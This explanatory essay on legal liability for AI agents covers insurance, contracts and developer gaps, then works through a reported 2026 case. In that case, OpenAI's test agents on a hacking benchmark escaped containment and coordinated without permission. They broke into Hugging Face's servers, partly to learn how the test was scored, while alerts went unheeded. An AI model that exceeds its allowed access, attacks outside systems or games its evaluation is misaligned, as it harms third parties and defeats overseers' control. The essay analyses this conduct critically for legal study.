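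In 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Vasquez was partly to blame because she failed at her job, but Uber had chosen to make one person with a monotonous task the main safeguard.

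In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car shared by a human driver and a machine driver killed a pedestrian. In some versions the machine drove and the human could intervene, and in others the roles were reversed. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

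Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore be too lenient with faulty automation. Their participants read short scenarios and heard no lawyers or expert witnesses, so real juries may do better. The verdict in *Benavides* doesn't show whether juries are too lenient. The jury assigned the driver twice Tesla's share of the fault, but that may be because he was pressing the accelerator, and the jury also punished Tesla severely.

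A company that deploys an AI agent may add a human approver mainly to have someone to blame. A court can check whether the approver had real control by asking what they could see, how much time they had, and whether they could realistically have refused.

### Contracts and insurance

The party a court orders to pay may not bear the final cost. The contractor could try to recover the $5 million from the developer, but software contracts often limit a supplier's liability to the fees paid over some period. If the contractor pays $20,000 a year and the limit is one year's fees, the developer owes at most 0.4% of the loss.

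Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, quoted by PYMNTS, point out that these limits bind only the companies that agree to them, not consumers or regulators. The EU Directive also prevents manufacturers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. Contracts can therefore move the cost between the developer and the deployer, usually towards whichever has less bargaining power, even if the other is better able to prevent the next accident.

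Schneier asks whether Visa, which has announced a partnership with OpenAI to build shopping agents, will take responsibility for purchases that customers don't want. Card companies already have rules for dividing the cost of fraud between banks and shops. A similar rule for agents could refund a plane ticket bought by mistake without anyone proving negligence. A company that had to pay for these refunds would also have a reason to set spending limits.

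Insurance turns an uncertain loss into a regular cost. An insurer that knew only about the contractor's 50 clean runs might set a premium based on a risk closer to 5.8% than 1.9%, and lower it after more tests. The contractor would have a financial reason to run those tests, whatever standard a court might later use.

Insurance works best when losses are independent. If an insurer covers 1,000 such jobs at a 1.9% risk each, it should expect about 19 losses, or $96 million, and would rarely see more than 30. But if all the agents run on one model with a hidden flaw, there might instead be a 1.9% chance that all 1,000 jobs fail together, which would cost $5 billion. The average loss is the same, but few insurers could survive a year in which every job failed. Since January 2026, standard policy wording from the data company Verisk has let American insurers exclude harm from generative AI, and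 a deployer may not notice the exclusion until it makes a claim.

### The gap for model developers

Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. The accounting firm, for example, has no contract with the developer, may not be able to sue it in negligence for a purely financial loss, and can't use the EU's product rules. In the United States, courts disagree about when software counts as a product. The firm's contractor signed away most of its own claim, and if it is a small company without insurance, the firm may recover almost nothing, even if the developer knew about the fault.

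The developer's position is somewhat weaker when a person suffers physical harm. The EU holds the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and a model inside an agent would probably count as a component. The developer can still avoid liability by proving that the fault came from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions. Developers and deployers will often blame each other, but they can be liable together, and the victim then doesn't have to wait for them to resolve their dispute.

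American courts may also let people sue a supplier as well as the business using its product, by treating the supplier as the business's agent. In a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its tool. The ruling did not decide whether Workday was liable, and the theory may not help much against a developer that sells a general model and has no part in any particular hiring decision.

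Members of Congress have proposed several ways to close the gap. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a draft by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that the draft would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

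The proposed AI LEAD Act, described in the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), would allow claims against both developers and deployers. A deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and able to pay. Without that condition, a victim could be left with a bankrupt developer after the court dismissed a solvent deployer. The proposal would shift more of the cost to the developer, though a deployer that misused the system or modified it without permission could still be liable.

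## A worked case: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A company that both develops and deploys an AI system can't blame a separate developer or deployer for what the system does. OpenAI filled both roles in July 2026, when agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### What happened

OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to obtain a secret code, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in an environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet. It left out some of the safeguards on its public products to measure the most the models could do. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

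The safeguards around the test failed. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

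Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI identified the agents after a security alert on 19 July and publicly acknowledged its models' role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

### What OpenAI could have predicted

The agents' ability to break into systems was the easiest part to foresee, because it was what the test measured. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) had reported results for earlier models in May. GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks, and GPT-5.5, dated seven weeks later, solved 120. Each agent had two hours per task, but one of Anthropic's models was also given six hours and kept solving new tasks with no clear sign of levelling off. OpenAI's July test included a stronger model and gave some agents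 far more computation than its public products allow, so the company had good reason to expect higher scores.

The main results came from software with its standard defences turned off, so high scores did not show that the agents could break into a working company. When Wang and colleagues turned the defences on and reran the 120 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, the model solved only 21. That figure is a lower bound, but it may have made a successful attack on a defended system seem unlikely.

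OpenAI measured the agents' propensity to attack anything outside the test only after the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Someone who knew the models only from ChatGPT would therefore have badly underestimated the risk. OpenAI had removed safeguards to measure a capability, and this also changed the models' propensity to attack.

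The choice of tasks made things worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and Wang and colleagues had warned that some might be impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Comparing the rates per task gives

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

so the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other. They rarely gave up, and some took greater risks as they spent more effort.

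Even a rare tendency would probably have shown itself in a test this large. Suppose an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of attacking something outside the test on each task. Over one pass through the benchmark, the chance of at least one such attack is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^898 ≈ 59%

and over ten passes it is more than 99.9%. If the agents can't communicate, one bad run stays one bad run. If they can, hundreds of others may join in.

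The scale of the coordination was the hardest part to predict. OpenAI trains some agents to divide up work and talk to one another, and it believes the habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. Unauthorised communication had increased during a training run, but OpenAI discovered this only when it went back over the records. The agents also changed one another's decisions, so tests of single agents could not have shown how many would join. One agent paused because nobody had asked it to harm an outside company, then continued after another told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part.

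### How much warning there was

In the May paper, Wang and colleagues found that agents often obtained the flag by exploiting a different flaw from the one they had been assigned. People who say there was warning of the risk can cite this finding.

| Model | Flags obtained | Through the assigned flaw | Through another flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 (17%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 (43%) |
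| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 (58%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 (31%) |

Usually the agent came across an easier flaw nearby. Less often, it decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and looked for a new one. Two OpenAI employees co-wrote the paper, so the company can hardly claim that it hadn't seen these results.

However, the other flaws were all in software that the benchmark had given the agents to attack. Wang and colleagues treated the agents' unintended routes as a sign of capability, not misconduct. They restricted the agents' internet access, partly in case the agents searched for answers, but reported no attacks on other companies. Their paper is decent evidence that agents will pursue a goal in unintended ways, but weak evidence that they will leave the test to do so.

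OpenAI's own observations were much stronger warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating without permission and noticed several cases of forbidden internet access. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team made repairs and the tests resumed, but according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the agents' communication channel or understand its significance.

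OpenAI's surprise is therefore only partly believable. The company probably did not expect the agents to choose Hugging Face, or 700 of them to take part. But it only needed to foresee that agents might attack some computer outside the test, because the same precautions would have protected any target. It had tried to isolate the test from the internet, presumably to prevent something like this, and some of its staff had known since May that the isolation was unreliable. The company as a whole had enough information to stop the test, even if no one person had all of it.

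### Responsibility, party by party

OpenAI developed the models and found afterwards that training had sometimes rewarded them for solving tasks by unintended means. It also deployed them, choosing their computing budget and which safeguards to leave out. Its staff set the tasks, so no outside user shares the blame. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders can't tell how clearly it told the agents to stay within the test.

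OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on this test. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may overstate what the monitors could have done in July, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the intrusion. But the staff who reviewed the alert on 27 June could have stopped the test without better technology.

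The legal scholar Kate Klonick has criticised the "rogue AI" account of the incident. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, quotes a similar view that the incident was "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had chosen to disable the safeguards. This view is right about responsibility, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and a developer that saw only human error would have no reason to change how it trains its models.

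The benchmark's creators bear much less responsibility. They limited internet access in their own tests, disclosed that some tasks might be impossible, and had no control over how OpenAI ran its version. At most, they now have a duty to warn the benchmark's other users.

The agents found previously unknown flaws in a supplier's software that stood between them and the internet. The supplier's duty is to look for such flaws with reasonable care and to repair them quickly once they are reported, as these were by OpenAI. But OpenAI chose to rely on this software to contain agents while testing their ability to attack software. The May paper had already described agents finding flaws that nobody had pointed out to them, so OpenAI could not safely assume that these agents would find none.

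Hugging Face's software also had unknown flaws, but the company had no warning of the test. It detected the attack and told the public before OpenAI had worked out who was responsible. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face owes those customers an explanation because it was looking after their data, but that does not make the attack its fault.

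### Intent under computer-crime law

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, and lets some victims sue. A person who did what the agents did would probably have broken this law. But no one at OpenAI appears to have intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, or to have known that they had. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion.

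They suggest that prosecutors could use a provision about recklessness, arguing that OpenAI ran a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world. The provision covers someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation and *recklessly* causes damage as a result. Running the model that way may well have been reckless, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the unauthorised access was intentional.

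The precedents Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limitation. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a customer's claim proceed after a software update unintentionally damaged a car's system. Both defendants had deliberately sent code to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents away from them.

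A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on 29 September, partly under California's own hacking law. That law also covers anyone who knowingly *causes* a computer to be accessed, which better fits a company acting through software, but LASST still has to prove knowledge. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). American courts usually find wilful blindness only when someone believed a fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Staff who looked into an alert and misjudged it don't clearly meet that test.

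Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from blaming the AI, but the law doesn't remove the need to prove knowledge.

### Negligence, and the agents' acts as the company's own

Negligence looks more promising because it does not depend on what anyone at OpenAI intended. OpenAI has published much of the evidence. Its blog post says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while its technical report, as quoted by Axios and Forlini, says that they "could have". The difference matters in court because missing a chance to prevent harm is negligent only if a reasonable company would have taken it.

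Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons for every decision to reduce safeguards, since a documented risk analysis can help rebut a claim of recklessness. A record of the 27 June decision could help either side, depending on the reasons recorded. Hugging Face might also have trouble recovering a purely financial loss.

LASST's complaint proposes a simpler rule: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." The closest existing model is employer liability. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the managers were careful. Under a similar rule for AI agents, courts would not need a long inquiry into who had seen which alert.

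The comparison with employees could also help OpenAI, because employers are often not liable for what an employee does for purely personal reasons. OpenAI could argue that the agents had abandoned their assigned work, but the stronger argument is that they were still trying to pass OpenAI's test. Lawmakers could avoid this dispute by making a company liable for whatever its agents do while running on its computers, whether or not the company assigned the task.

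Such a rule is easier to defend for compensation than for punishment. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". If a court treated that sentence as knowledge and attributed it to OpenAI, it could convict the company of an intentional crime that no person there had intended. A court could make OpenAI pay for the damage without deciding whether a neural network can know anything.

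### The outside investigation

On 26 August, the day OpenAI published its own findings, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor wrote it. Its independence is in dispute because OpenAI requested it, limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, and supplied the data, including about 1,300 transcripts.

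METR and Redwood were independent enough to correct OpenAI's first account. In July, OpenAI said the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the flags and broke in mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI's August account also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the right flag.

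The restriction on dates is a more serious problem than the invitation. The observations in May, the alert on 27 June and the outage in early July all came before the period under review. The analysis is good evidence of what the agents did, but it therefore can't show whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped them sooner. To determine that, an investigator needs the power to choose the dates and demand documents.

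California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had that power, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. Xinhua reports that, according to his later complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the public did not know about most of the incidents until the state investigated.

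### Anthropic's disclosure and the lawsuits

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review records of its own security tests. Anthropic found that several Claude models had broken into the production systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration, which had left some test environments connected to the internet even though the models had been told they had no access. A model that believes it is offline might mistake a real company's server for part of the test, so these cases are weaker evidence of a tendency to leave the assigned scope. The human error is easier to identify, since someone could have checked the connection beforehand.

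Meta made a similar disclosure. After these announcements, a developer running such a test can't plausibly claim that an attack on an outsider was unforeseeable.

Hugging Face decided not to sue OpenAI, so other people have had to bring the question of OpenAI's fault to court. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in OpenAI's July statement that his company was grateful for the collaboration, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to models to improve its defences. A victim can have good business reasons not to sue, so the decision is weak evidence about whether OpenAI was at fault.

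LASST is one of them. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, and is not asking for damages. LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to dealing with the hack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as calling the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's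 later finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost it far more.

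OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That is a weak defence to a charge of carelessness, though it may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue. Judge Learned Hand wrote in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that went to sea without working radios, that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.
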